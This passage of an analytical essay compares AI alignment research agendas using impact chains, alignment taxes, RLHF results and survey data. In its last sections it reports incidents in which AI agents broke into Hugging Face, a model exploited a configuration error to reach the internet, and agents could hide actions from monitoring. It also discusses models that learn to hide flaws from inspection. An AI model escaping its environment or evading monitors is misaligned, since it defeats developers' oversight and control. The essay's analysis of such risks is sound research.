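After his assessment, Dewey was ambivalent about giving MIRI more money, since he thought its HRAD team was already about the right size to find out whether the work was more useful than it looked. Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support from a $500,000 grant in 2016 to $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), a main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety, and no one comparable whom Open Philanthropy had found before was so enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research overall but became more confident that it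 had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It made further grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, whose members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that its work would produce significant results in time, because AI had advanced so quickly. Dewey's estimate had assumed that the work would produce such results in time. His doubts about whether the theory would apply to real systems may also have been right, but MIRI didn't give them as its reason. MIRI's leaders turned to other priorities, and the organisation began trying to persuade policymakers and the public to halt frontier AI development.

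Training on human feedback, by contrast, became standard practice among AI developers. But its common form falls short of what Dewey had hoped for, because it rewards answers that people prefer without establishing that they would endorse the reasoning behind each one. The method's success is strong evidence that the agenda applies to real systems, but much weaker evidence that it will align far more capable ones. Efforts to align those more capable systems have also run into trouble. MIRI reported in the same newsletter that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, launched the year before to solve alignment within four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said that it had struggled to get enough computing power. By then, Christiano had moved into government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

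Funders now put much of their effort into studying existing models. When Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, it listed jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment in language models first. Theory still has supporters, though some of them want theory that researchers can test as they go. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that without an effective theory of training, developers are essentially building very capable AI by trial and error. One problem it poses is to predict how sensitive a model's internal settings are to its training data, and researchers can check such predictions on existing models.

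Researchers who still work on agent foundations describe a more modest way for theory to be useful than the one Dewey judged. *How theory can help AI safety*, a statement by a group of them, concedes that it is very hard to see how an abstract mathematics paper would change what programmers at OpenAI type. The group thinks a theory might prove that something is possible. If researchers found a mathematical description of a system that reliably lets people correct it, engineers would have a strong reason to build to that description. A theory might also show that an approach is hopeless, much as chaos theory explains why nobody should try to forecast the weather a month ahead. The group doesn't expect engineers to calculate a design directly from its theories, as they can calculate a cannonball's path from Newton's laws.

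The group thinks its work will most likely yield qualitative results. Programmers avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input size because they know it will be too slow, even without calculating the exact time. Similarly, a theorem might show that under reasonable assumptions the probability of a certain outcome shrinks exponentially, or that some training strategy has a real chance of producing a correctable agent. Later work would have to turn the result into advice on how to write training code.

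If this is right, Dewey's requirement of a complete description that survives approximation was too strict, and his 25% may have been too low for what the field now hopes to deliver. But the link remains, because a theorem can guide developers only if its assumptions roughly hold for the systems they are training, and someone still has to check that they do.

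## Judging many agendas against one list of requirements

Dewey put numbers on several of the steps HRAD had to get through, but on none for learning from humans. One way to avoid such lopsided comparisons is to judge every agenda against the same list of requirements. Hubinger (2020), then a researcher at MIRI, did this in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He described 11 ways to build advanced AI with machine learning and asked the same four questions about each.

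### Hubinger's four tests

- Outer alignment: if a model really tried to achieve the objective its developers trained it on, would we like that model?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that really tries to achieve that objective, rather than one with some other goal that happens to score well in training?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train a system this way without losing the lead?
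- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI for?

Hubinger included competitiveness because doing nothing is safe, in that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but doesn't prevent one either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps both competitiveness tests, renames training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness", and relates both to the alignment tax, the extra resources an aligned system needs or the performance it loses.

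Two of the 11 proposals show how much the test results can differ. In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the answers the pair produces. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. With unlimited training, the model would answer like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. From time to time, a person helped by an earlier version of the model inspects the new one for signs of deception, using transparency tools (methods for working out what is happening inside a model).

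In microscope AI, developers train a model only to predict data and use transparency tools to check that it isn't optimising for anything. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned. People make decisions with that knowledge, and the AI never acts.

| Test | Imitative amplification | Microscope AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on whether the tree of people would give safe answers | Probably fails if prediction becomes perfect |
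| Inner alignment | Inspectors must catch deception before the model learns to hide it | Inspectors must be able to tell optimising from predicting, and stop if they find any |
| Training competitiveness | Likely for reasoning, unlikely for fine motor control | Likely for training the predictor, uncertain for extracting what it knows |
| Performance competitiveness | Depends on whether people can split hard problems into easier ones | "Perhaps the biggest question mark", because the AI takes no actions |

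Amplification and microscope AI both have to be performance competitive, but they could fail for different reasons. Amplification fails if hard problems need sudden insights that a tree of people can't reproduce. Microscope AI fails if customers want AI that acts for them. If they mainly want help with a few big decisions, such as those a chief executive makes, either proposal might be enough. If they want millions of small decisions, microscope AI is too slow, because a person has to make each one. Performance competitiveness should stay in the comparison even though every proposal needs it, because it is microscope AI's main weakness.

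Hubinger calls all four components necessary, but he doesn't reject microscope AI even though it probably fails the outer alignment test. It probably fails because of Christiano's argument that deceptive optimisation might arise in a perfect predictor. Real models are far from perfect, and inspectors might catch any optimisation that did arise. Giving microscope AI a 0.1 for outer alignment and multiplying it into the chain would therefore penalise the proposal for a problem that another of its steps may prevent. The chain should instead include the probability that the actual trained model is safe, given that the inspections work.

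How useful it is to pass all four tests also varies by proposal. In STEM AI, developers train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns enough about people to deceive them well. Such a system might cure major diseases, but Hubinger points out that it couldn't help align the next system, because its safety depends on never thinking about humans, and that its inventions could make dangerous AI easier to build.

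Hubinger gave no probabilities, and he warned that he was judging his own versions of the proposals, which their inventors might not endorse. Researchers also disagree about where outer alignment ends and inner alignment begins. Hubinger's test for outer alignment is whether we would like the result of perfect training on unlimited data. Nobody can run that test, so some experimenters instead check for bad feedback on the actual training data. John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, argues that developers have chosen the wrong objective if it does not carry over to every situation.

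Suppose a system behaves badly in a situation that its training never covered. By the experimenters' definition, it can pass the outer alignment test and fail the inner one, while by Wentworth's it fails the outer test. The system is equally dangerous under both definitions, but two agendas' scores for outer alignment can't be compared if their supporters define it differently.

### The 2021 risk diagrams

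In 2021 the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project tried to map the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk in one large diagram, with boxes for claims and arrows for how they depend on each other. The diagram gave three ways to avoid a misaligned system that could do almost all economically relevant information processing: nobody builds a system that capable, people correct its faults as they go, or someone works out beforehand how to align it. The project's contributors said that the part on safety research was the least finished, partly because it was unclear, for many agendas, how they were supposed to reduce risk.

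Their most detailed example was iterated distillation and amplification, the family of methods that includes imitative amplification. They started with whether the research would be good enough before very capable AI arrives. Investment and luck determine when the research reaches that point, and an early warning of powerful AI might speed it up.

The method must also meet three conditions to be competitive. Training must not be prohibitively expensive, the finished system must be competitive to run, and a team of aligned agents must be able to outperform a single agent and reach any level of ability. Lastly, the method must be outer aligned at optimum, meaning that every model with the best possible score on the training objective at least tries to do what its overseer wants. In the diagram, the agenda succeeds if and only if it meets all five conditions.

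For foundational research, which in practice meant HRAD, the contributors drew the same race and only two other boxes, for whether such a theory is possible and how difficult it is to find. They had wanted to draw more, but when they tried to map the debate about HRAD, people disagreed about what was being debated, and a discussion of three possible interpretations ended without consensus. They had chosen amplification as their main example because its supporters had published more detail than most.

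The number of boxes therefore reflected how much people had written about an agenda and how well they understood each other. Assigning every box a probability of 0.7 would make foundational research look twice as likely to succeed as amplification, only because it has fewer boxes. A system designed from theory could also be too expensive to train or too slow to run. The diagram has no boxes for these problems, presumably because nobody could describe the system well enough to ask whether it would have them.

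The two "success" boxes also meant different things, so comparing their probabilities would mean comparing a contribution with a finished solution. The contributors noted that amplification seemed to address outer alignment but not necessarily inner alignment, so the agenda could succeed in the diagram even if training produced a deceptive model. They treated its success as making AI systems easier to correct, which improves the chance of fixing faults along the way. Success in foundational research counted directly towards aligning AI beforehand.

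The race to finish before very capable AI arrives is the only requirement that appears in both diagrams, but the two agendas may not be equally likely to meet it. Suppose very capable AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 15. An agenda that needs 4 more years is certain to finish in time, and one that needs 10 has a 50% chance. If very capable AI arrived 6 years later in both cases and the research took no longer, both agendas would be certain to finish in time, and the race would no longer affect the comparison.

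### Either route or both

In the diagram, any one of the three ways to avoid misaligned AI is enough, but amplification must meet all of its own conditions. If two independent routes succeed with probabilities a and b, then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

P(both succeed) = a × b

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the chance of success is 0.44 if either route suffices and 0.06 if success requires both. Confusing the two cases would change the answer sevenfold, more than most disagreements about the probabilities would.

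Whether either route suffices or success requires both also changes where to spend money. Suppose b is 0.2 and a grant would raise a by 0.05. If either route suffices, the grant adds 0.05 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.04 to the probability of success. If success requires both, it adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Suppose other researchers then raise b to 0.8. The grant now adds 0.01 if either route suffices and 0.04 if success requires both. So when one agenda becomes more likely to succeed, funders have reason to spend less on its substitutes and more on work that must succeed alongside it.

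Lists of research priorities often contain both kinds of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides research on building trustworthy systems into specifying what a system is for, designing and building it, and verifying that it works as specified. These are steps in one chain, and verification is of little use if the specification is wrong. Ranking the three against each other and funding only the top one would therefore be a mistake.

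Routes may also not be independent. In reply to the 2021 project, a researcher explained that his agenda is useful mainly if people reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithms to build powerful AI before they build it some other way. Work on today's methods is useful mainly if they don't. If the two agendas can never both work, we add their probabilities, so 0.3 and 0.2 make 0.5. At the other extreme, the less likely agenda might work only in worlds where the other works too, perhaps because both need alignment to be easy. The total is then 0.3, the same as for the more likely agenda alone.

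### Agendas that support other agendas

The project's contributors drew a mostly separate path for each agenda, so their diagrams couldn't fit transparency research, which could help along several paths. Developers could use transparency tools to spot a bad system and start again, to learn to design better ones, or to judge how a system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Many of Hubinger's proposals, including both in the table, also use these tools.

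Transparency is valuable because it can make links in other agendas' chains more likely to hold. Understanding a model doesn't make it safe, so an evaluator who gave transparency its own chain ending in a safe system would have to assign that chain a probability near zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that amplification has a 10% chance of success, including a 0.4 chance on inner alignment, and microscope AI has a 4% chance, including 0.2 on inner alignment. If better tools raise both inner alignment chances by 0.1, the totals become 12.5% and 6%. If the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one works rises from 13.6% to about 17.8%. That is probably too high, because both proposals would suffer if the tools didn't work.

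Transparency tools might not work. Nobody has settled what it means to understand a model well enough to rule out deception. Understanding larger models could take too much labour, and tools developed for one kind of model might not carry over to another. The tools could even make the steps they were meant to support less likely to succeed, since a model that developers train to pass an inspection may learn to hide its flaws.

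*Pragmatic interpretability*, from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, describes a newer agenda with a similar role. Its researchers use simple transparency methods to quickly build monitoring and control tools, such as ones that detect hidden goals. Someone then has to use those tools, perhaps as part of the separate control agenda, which aims to get useful work out of AI systems even if they are trying to subvert their overseers.

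### Theories of change in the Shallow review

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives many agendas a theory of change, but in forms that are hard to compare. The entry for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, describes a mechanism in which developers erase the knowledge and the model becomes safer. The entry for iterative alignment instead lists about a dozen assumptions, including that progress is smooth, that deception is hard for a model without practice, and that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities. If we gave each of 12 assumptions an 80% chance and multiplied them, iterative alignment would have a 7% chance of working, while unlearning would have only one or two steps to multiply. But unlearning surely needs assumptions too, which its entry doesn't list.

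The same assumptions appear word for word in two entries in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety: *Inoculation prompting*, on prompting mild misbehaviour in training so that it doesn't spread, and *Inference-time*, on steering a model by changing its internal activity as it runs. Because the two techniques share all these assumptions, a comparison between them depends only on how well each works if the assumptions hold, which the entries' theories of change don't cover.

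The review also labels agendas by target case, meaning how bad a situation they are designed for. Steering targets the average case, unlearning a pessimistic case, and control the worst case. Suppose the optimistic assumptions have a 60% chance of holding, steering works with probability 0.5 if they hold and 0.02 if they don't, and control works with probability 0.3 either way. Overall, steering and control are then almost equally likely to work, at 0.308 and 0.3. But control is 15 times as likely to work when the assumptions fail, which matters more if most of the danger comes from those cases.

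*Orthodox Problems*, from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, sorts agendas by the problem they might help to solve. It lists 24 for specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility, which means getting a system to accept shutdown or correction. Suppose that a safe system needs both problems solved, that the 30 agendas are all different, and that each has an independent 5% chance of solving its problem. Then the chance of solving the values problem is 71%, the chance of solving corrigibility is 26%, and the chance of solving both is 19%. A 25th agenda on values would raise the chance of solving both by 0.4 percentage points, while a seventh on corrigibility would raise it by 2.6.

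The review is better as a starting point than as evidence. Its compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader from AE Studio, which the review covers, reported that the titles listed for three of the studio's outputs appeared to be invented, although the links were correct, and that one listed critique didn't seem to exist.

### What the 2025 expert survey measured

O'Brien and colleagues asked everyone the same questions in their survey, which ranked research areas by importance times tractability. They invited 515 researchers between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 replied. About half were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or for nonprofits.

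Research on emerging abilities ranked immediately ahead of tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22 out of 25) and tests for deception and related abilities (20.19). By the authors' count, six of the top ten areas evaluated dangerous capabilities. More theoretical work scored lower. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, scored 14.35, iterated distillation and amplification scored 12.89, and embedded agency, a problem closely associated with MIRI, scored 10.96.

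Amplification scored higher than embedded agency on importance (4.00 against 3.55) but only slightly higher on tractability (3.22 against 3.09). The raters therefore seem to have thought the two areas differed more in how much a solution would matter than in what $10 million would buy, which is close to Dewey's doubt about HRAD. But the two areas were in different categories, so largely different people may have rated them.

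The tractability question covers early progress along an impact chain, and the importance question starts from solutions that are already in use. Neither covers the step from an advance to a solution. That step may be short for weapons tests, since a better test is useful as soon as it exists, but it could be very long for eliciting latent knowledge. Ratings that leave it out are therefore probably too favorable to the more ambitious areas.

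Leaving out adoption may instead make the ranking too favorable to the evaluations. A test protects people only if a developer responds to a bad result by holding back the model or fixing it. We don't know which omission matters more, so we can't use the ranking to decide whether to fund tests or solutions.

The averages can also hide sharp disagreement. Verifiable and robust AI architectures averaged a middling 3.33 for tractability, but the 12 ratings had a variance of almost 3, so they were spread towards both ends of the scale. O'Brien and colleagues also dropped 29 areas that received too few ratings, including everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, so an area's absence from the ranking doesn't mean it was rated badly.

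### Writing comparable chains

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by putting all the chains in one table before estimating anything. She starts by giving every chain the same end point, such as developers deploying very capable AI that does what people want. She must then extend any chain that stops at outer alignment to include the other steps needed to reach that end point.

She then lists the links for all the agendas at once, at the same level of detail. A good rule is to split a link only if different evidence bears on its parts, and then to split it for every agenda. If she finds a new difficulty in one agenda, she checks whether the others have a version of it. She writes "unknown" where nobody has worked out the answer and leaves a cell blank only if the agenda doesn't need the link. She marks which links are shared last. The table shows the result for the two agendas that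 the 2021 project drew unevenly.

| Link | Amplification | Foundational research | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds very capable AI | Needed | Needed | Leave out |
| The research is ready first | Needed | Needed, probably with further to go | Keep |
| The target is safe | The tree of people gives safe answers | The theory describes a safe agent | Keep |
| The real system matches the target | Training doesn't produce a deceptive model | The theory survives approximation | Keep |
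| A leading team can afford to build it | Depends on human time and inspections | Unknown | Keep, with a wide range |
| It can do the work people want | Hard problems split into easier ones | Unknown | Keep, with a wide range |
| Developers adopt it | Needed | Needed | Leave out only if the odds are equal |

Only the top link clearly cancels out of the comparison. The rest are shared requirements that the agendas could meet with different probabilities. An evaluator estimating those probabilities should judge both agendas on one link before moving to the next, so that a gloomy mood or a strict standard affects both. Each estimate is still conditional on the earlier links holding for the same agenda.

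The evaluator assesses transparency through the agendas that use it rather than in its own column. She estimates how much improved tools would change those agendas' cells, then adds up the effects on the final outcome. If an agenda could succeed in two ways, she gives each way a column and combines them at the end according to whether they are independent, mutually exclusive or overlapping.

The 2021 contributors asked researchers to supply this kind of information themselves, and described an imaginary agenda as a model. The description includes the outcome, the kind of AI progress assumed, and the expected performance (within 20% of an unaligned system's). It also states that the agenda relies on someone else solving outer alignment. It gives the chance of a workable method within five years as 5% with current resources and 20% with more. A funder could use those two estimates directly,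 because they show that her money would raise the chance of a workable method by 15 percentage points if the rest of the chain held.

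## Developer adoption and competitive pressure: a shared step with unequal odds

Every alignment agenda needs developers to use its results, but the history of training on human feedback suggests that it is usually a mistake to give adoption the same probability in every chain and cancel it out of the comparison. Developers adopted that method partly because it made their products better. They will probably be less willing to adopt a method that makes products worse or needs a different kind of system. Unequal odds of adoption were enough to reverse the ranking of agendas T and E.

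### Three alignment taxes

An alignment tax is whatever a developer gives up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax is zero, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, aligning a system would destroy all of its performance.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. The performance tax is any ability the system loses through alignment. The development tax is what the developer spends on researchers, computing power and human feedback to align the system. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model aligned enough to release.

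Leike suggests pricing lost performance by the extra computing power that the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to catch up with the unaligned one. If it catches up by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, because three of the four are extra. (Leike puts it at 40%, which would be right if the model made one attempt before starting on the four.)

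Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and ended up with fewer users. He admits this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. Even a company without rivals would have reasons to avoid the taxes, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay means lost sales.

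Performance taxes matter much less if the developer doesn't plan to sell the system. Some agendas, for example, would use AI inside a company to do alignment research. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises the cost only to 11%. Delay is still a problem, because alignment research that falls behind is useful only if developers wait for it. So two methods with the same performance tax can have very different chances of adoption, depending on what developers want the system for.

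### How training on human feedback spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

- Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
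- Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
- The researchers trained GPT-3 by trial and error on another 31,000 prompts to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. Most of the test prompts came from people using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have given it an advantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts written for GPT-3.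 On tasks where everything in the answer should have come from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The training did have a performance tax. InstructGPT's scores fell on public tests of reading comprehension, on choosing a sensible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by changing what the third step maximised. In simplified form, it was

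reward score − β × (drift from the imitation-trained model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

The first version had γ = 0, so nothing rewarded the model for keeping its general knowledge of language. With γ above zero, the scores recovered on every test, although GPT-3 remained ahead on reading comprehension and translation. Raising β to hold the model closer to its starting point worked much worse, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

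The other taxes were also low. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Leike roughly guesses that the whole effort, including staff and contractors, came to 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and he reports that OpenAI could later do the same job in three by reusing data and code. By 2023, OpenAI was using RLHF for GPT-4 and Anthropic was using it for Claude.

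Most customers found InstructGPT more useful than an unaligned model of similar size, so for them the overall performance tax was negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* therefore questions whether zero is the best developers can hope for. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not use a technique with a high tax.

However, this is weak evidence that developers will make sacrifices for safety. The contractors who trained InstructGPT put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and the model usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Developers had adopted a method that made models more helpful, and it also provided some of the safety that alignment researchers wanted. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method from 2017 to 2020, still defends his decision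 to do so in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, but he rejects any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thinks ChatGPT would probably have used RLHF "or something else equally good" even if alignment researchers had not worked on RLHF. The commenter points out that the team that built ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. If so, commercial appeal makes a method more likely to be adopted but lowers the marginal value of working on it, since somebody else would probably have developed it soon afterwards. A funder who looks only at the adoption link would therefore overestimate the value of that work.

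### The cost of safety training in reasoning models

More recent models work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this reasoning ability models lose when developers train them to refuse harmful requests. They used three 32-billion-parameter models, s1.1, DeepSeek32B and LIMO, which other researchers had made by training the same Qwen model on different reasoning data. They trained each one on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal puts a short fixed thought before each refusal, while SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning.

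The table shows results for s1.1. Accuracy is the average over three tests of mathematics and science. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1, before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

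Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points, more than the 23 that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original Qwen. Training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain on eight high-end chips, so nearly all of the alignment tax was lost accuracy, which a developer who planned only for the training would have missed.

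The loss of accuracy from safety training varied widely between models. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by 1 point, s1.1's by 7 and LIMO's by 8. Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost less because SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model and so resembled what it already wrote. But the share of DeepSeek32B's answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO's share rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so it lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. LIMO's result doesn't fit the paper's account of a trade-off between safety and accuracy.

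These figures probably overstate the loss a leading developer would face. The experiment trained the models on safety examples alone, without anything like the ordinary text that had repaired InstructGPT's scores. An automated judge classified which answers were harmful, and the example Huang and colleagues discuss is a question about a Spanish swear word. Refusing to answer it makes a model less useful and does little for safety.

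Later work suggests that the tax can be reduced. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that do this, though a slight loss remains. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews others, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning can give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, and tries to avoid any drop by using rewards that a program can check and examples of moderate difficulty.

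*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. This is good evidence that a model can be both safe and good at reasoning. It doesn't show that safety training no longer reduces reasoning ability, because we don't know how well those three would have reasoned without it.

Even two datasets made for the same purpose can therefore have very different alignment taxes, so a developer might use one and reject the other. Two agendas are likely to differ more.

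### Which part of adoption cancels

Adoption combines a question about the developer with a question about the method. Let w be the chance that a developer is willing to give up anything for safety, and let a be the chance that a willing developer chooses a particular method. If only willing developers would use the method, then

P(adoption) = w × a

Two agendas that need the same developer at the same time share the willingness w, just as T and E shared the 0.75 in the earlier example, so w cancels when we compare them. That leaves only the two values of a, which depend on how much each method costs, how well it fits the developer's existing training, whether its benefits are visible, and whether it is ready when the developer needs it.

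RLHF suited OpenAI because the company could apply it to a model it already had. Microscope AI would require customers to do without AI that acts for them, and highly reliable agent design might have required a new kind of system. The agendas also differ in how visible their benefits are. Users notice at once when a model follows instructions better, but they and the developer may never see a method prevent deception in rare situations.

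The formula has to change if developers might adopt a method for purely commercial reasons. Let b be the chance that an unwilling developer adopts it anyway:

P(adoption) = w × a + (1 − w) × b

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one method improves the product and has a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, while another is costly and has a = 0.6 and b = 0.

| Chance that the developer is willing (w) | Product-improving method | Costly method | Ratio |
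|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 13.5 |

The ratio now depends heavily on w, so willingness no longer cancels. It would cancel if both methods were so expensive that no unwilling developer would adopt them. An evaluator can therefore ignore willingness when comparing two expensive agendas, but has to estimate it when comparing an expensive agenda with something like RLHF.

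The same formula gives the value of making developers more willing, for example through public pressure or regulation. Raising w by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the costly method's chance of adoption and only 0.01 to the other method's. Someone who expects such efforts to succeed has more reason to back research on costly methods.

A low tax can also do harm. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* warns that good plans could give people an excuse to call for developing AI at full speed, which would be disastrous if the plans failed. Developers are likely to adopt such a plan, but the value of the whole chain depends on what happens if the method fails after they have come to rely on it.

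### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Recent events at OpenAI give some evidence about the common part. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. In August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to research.

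OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of what models do with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious breach is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. That is twice the overhead that Leike thought might be prohibitive, but he was writing about products on the market. Much of OpenAI's extra computing power went to monitoring training, evaluations and a model that it had not yet released, where customers could not compare prices.

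After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company blocked internet access, set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

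So at least one leading developer has been willing to give up weeks of training and a good deal of money. But it did so after alarming incidents, and that willingness may fade when nothing has gone wrong for a while. The pauses are also little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a permanently weaker product, or of what its competitors would do. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common safety standards across the industry. If every company had to accept the same burdens, none would lose customers by doing so, and developers would be much more likely to adopt methods that add expense, delay training or weaken the product.

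The measures OpenAI chose also show why a method's readiness belongs in the specific part. OpenAI isolated untrusted code, restricted network access and monitored its models, using techniques that engineers could put in place within weeks. A theoretical agenda ten years from a usable method could not have benefited in the same way, however willing OpenAI was.

Even when a developer adopts a safeguard, it may not work as intended. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. The Straits Times reports that agents could have exploited one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An impact chain should therefore include the chance that developers will implement a method well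 enough for it to work, which is lower than the chance that they will adopt it at all.

### When willingness also affects the research

A developer that cares about safety will probably give alignment researchers more staff, time and computing power. Its concern for safety can therefore affect both whether the research succeeds and whether anyone uses it. Because these two links are correlated, multiplying their average probabilities gives the wrong probability that both happen.

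Suppose that high and low willingness are equally likely. All the numbers here are invented.

| | High willingness | Low willingness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical success | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Adoption | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *Both* | *0.18* | *0.004* | *0.092* |

The agenda has a 0.092 chance of getting through both links, but multiplying the average chances gives 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06, about a third too low. The missing 0.032 is the covariance between the links. The evaluator can correct the estimate by conditioning adoption on research success, as with the hidden common cause in the election forecast. If the research has succeeded, there is a five-in-six chance that willingness was high, which raises the chance of adoption from 0.5 to about 0.77. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.77 gives the correct 0.092.

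Suppose a second agenda's researchers work at universities with their own funding. Its chance of technical success is 0.12 whether or not developers are willing, and developers would adopt its method with the same probabilities as before, 0.9 if willing and 0.1 if not. Both agendas then have a 0.12 chance of technical success and a 0.5 chance of adoption, but the second agenda's chance of achieving both is only 0.06. Adoption doesn't cancel out when comparing the agendas, because its probability given technical success is about 0.77 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

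The better agenda also depends on the scenario, with the first leading by 0.18 to 0.108 if willingness is high and the second by 0.012 to 0.004 if it is low. Weighting the scenarios by their probability, the first is ahead unless the chance of high willingness is below 10%. A funder who mostly wants to guard against careless developers might still prefer the second, because almost all of the first agenda's successes come when developers are already inclined to be careful.

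### Ranking agendas by the kind of competition

In the earlier tables, the last shared link was that the safer system survives competition, and every agenda had the same 0.6 chance. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, shows why giving them all the same chance may be wrong. His categories include cost and performance, as Hubinger's tests do, but he treats the date when a system is ready as a separate category. He then asks which of the three would decide who controls the future in different scenarios.

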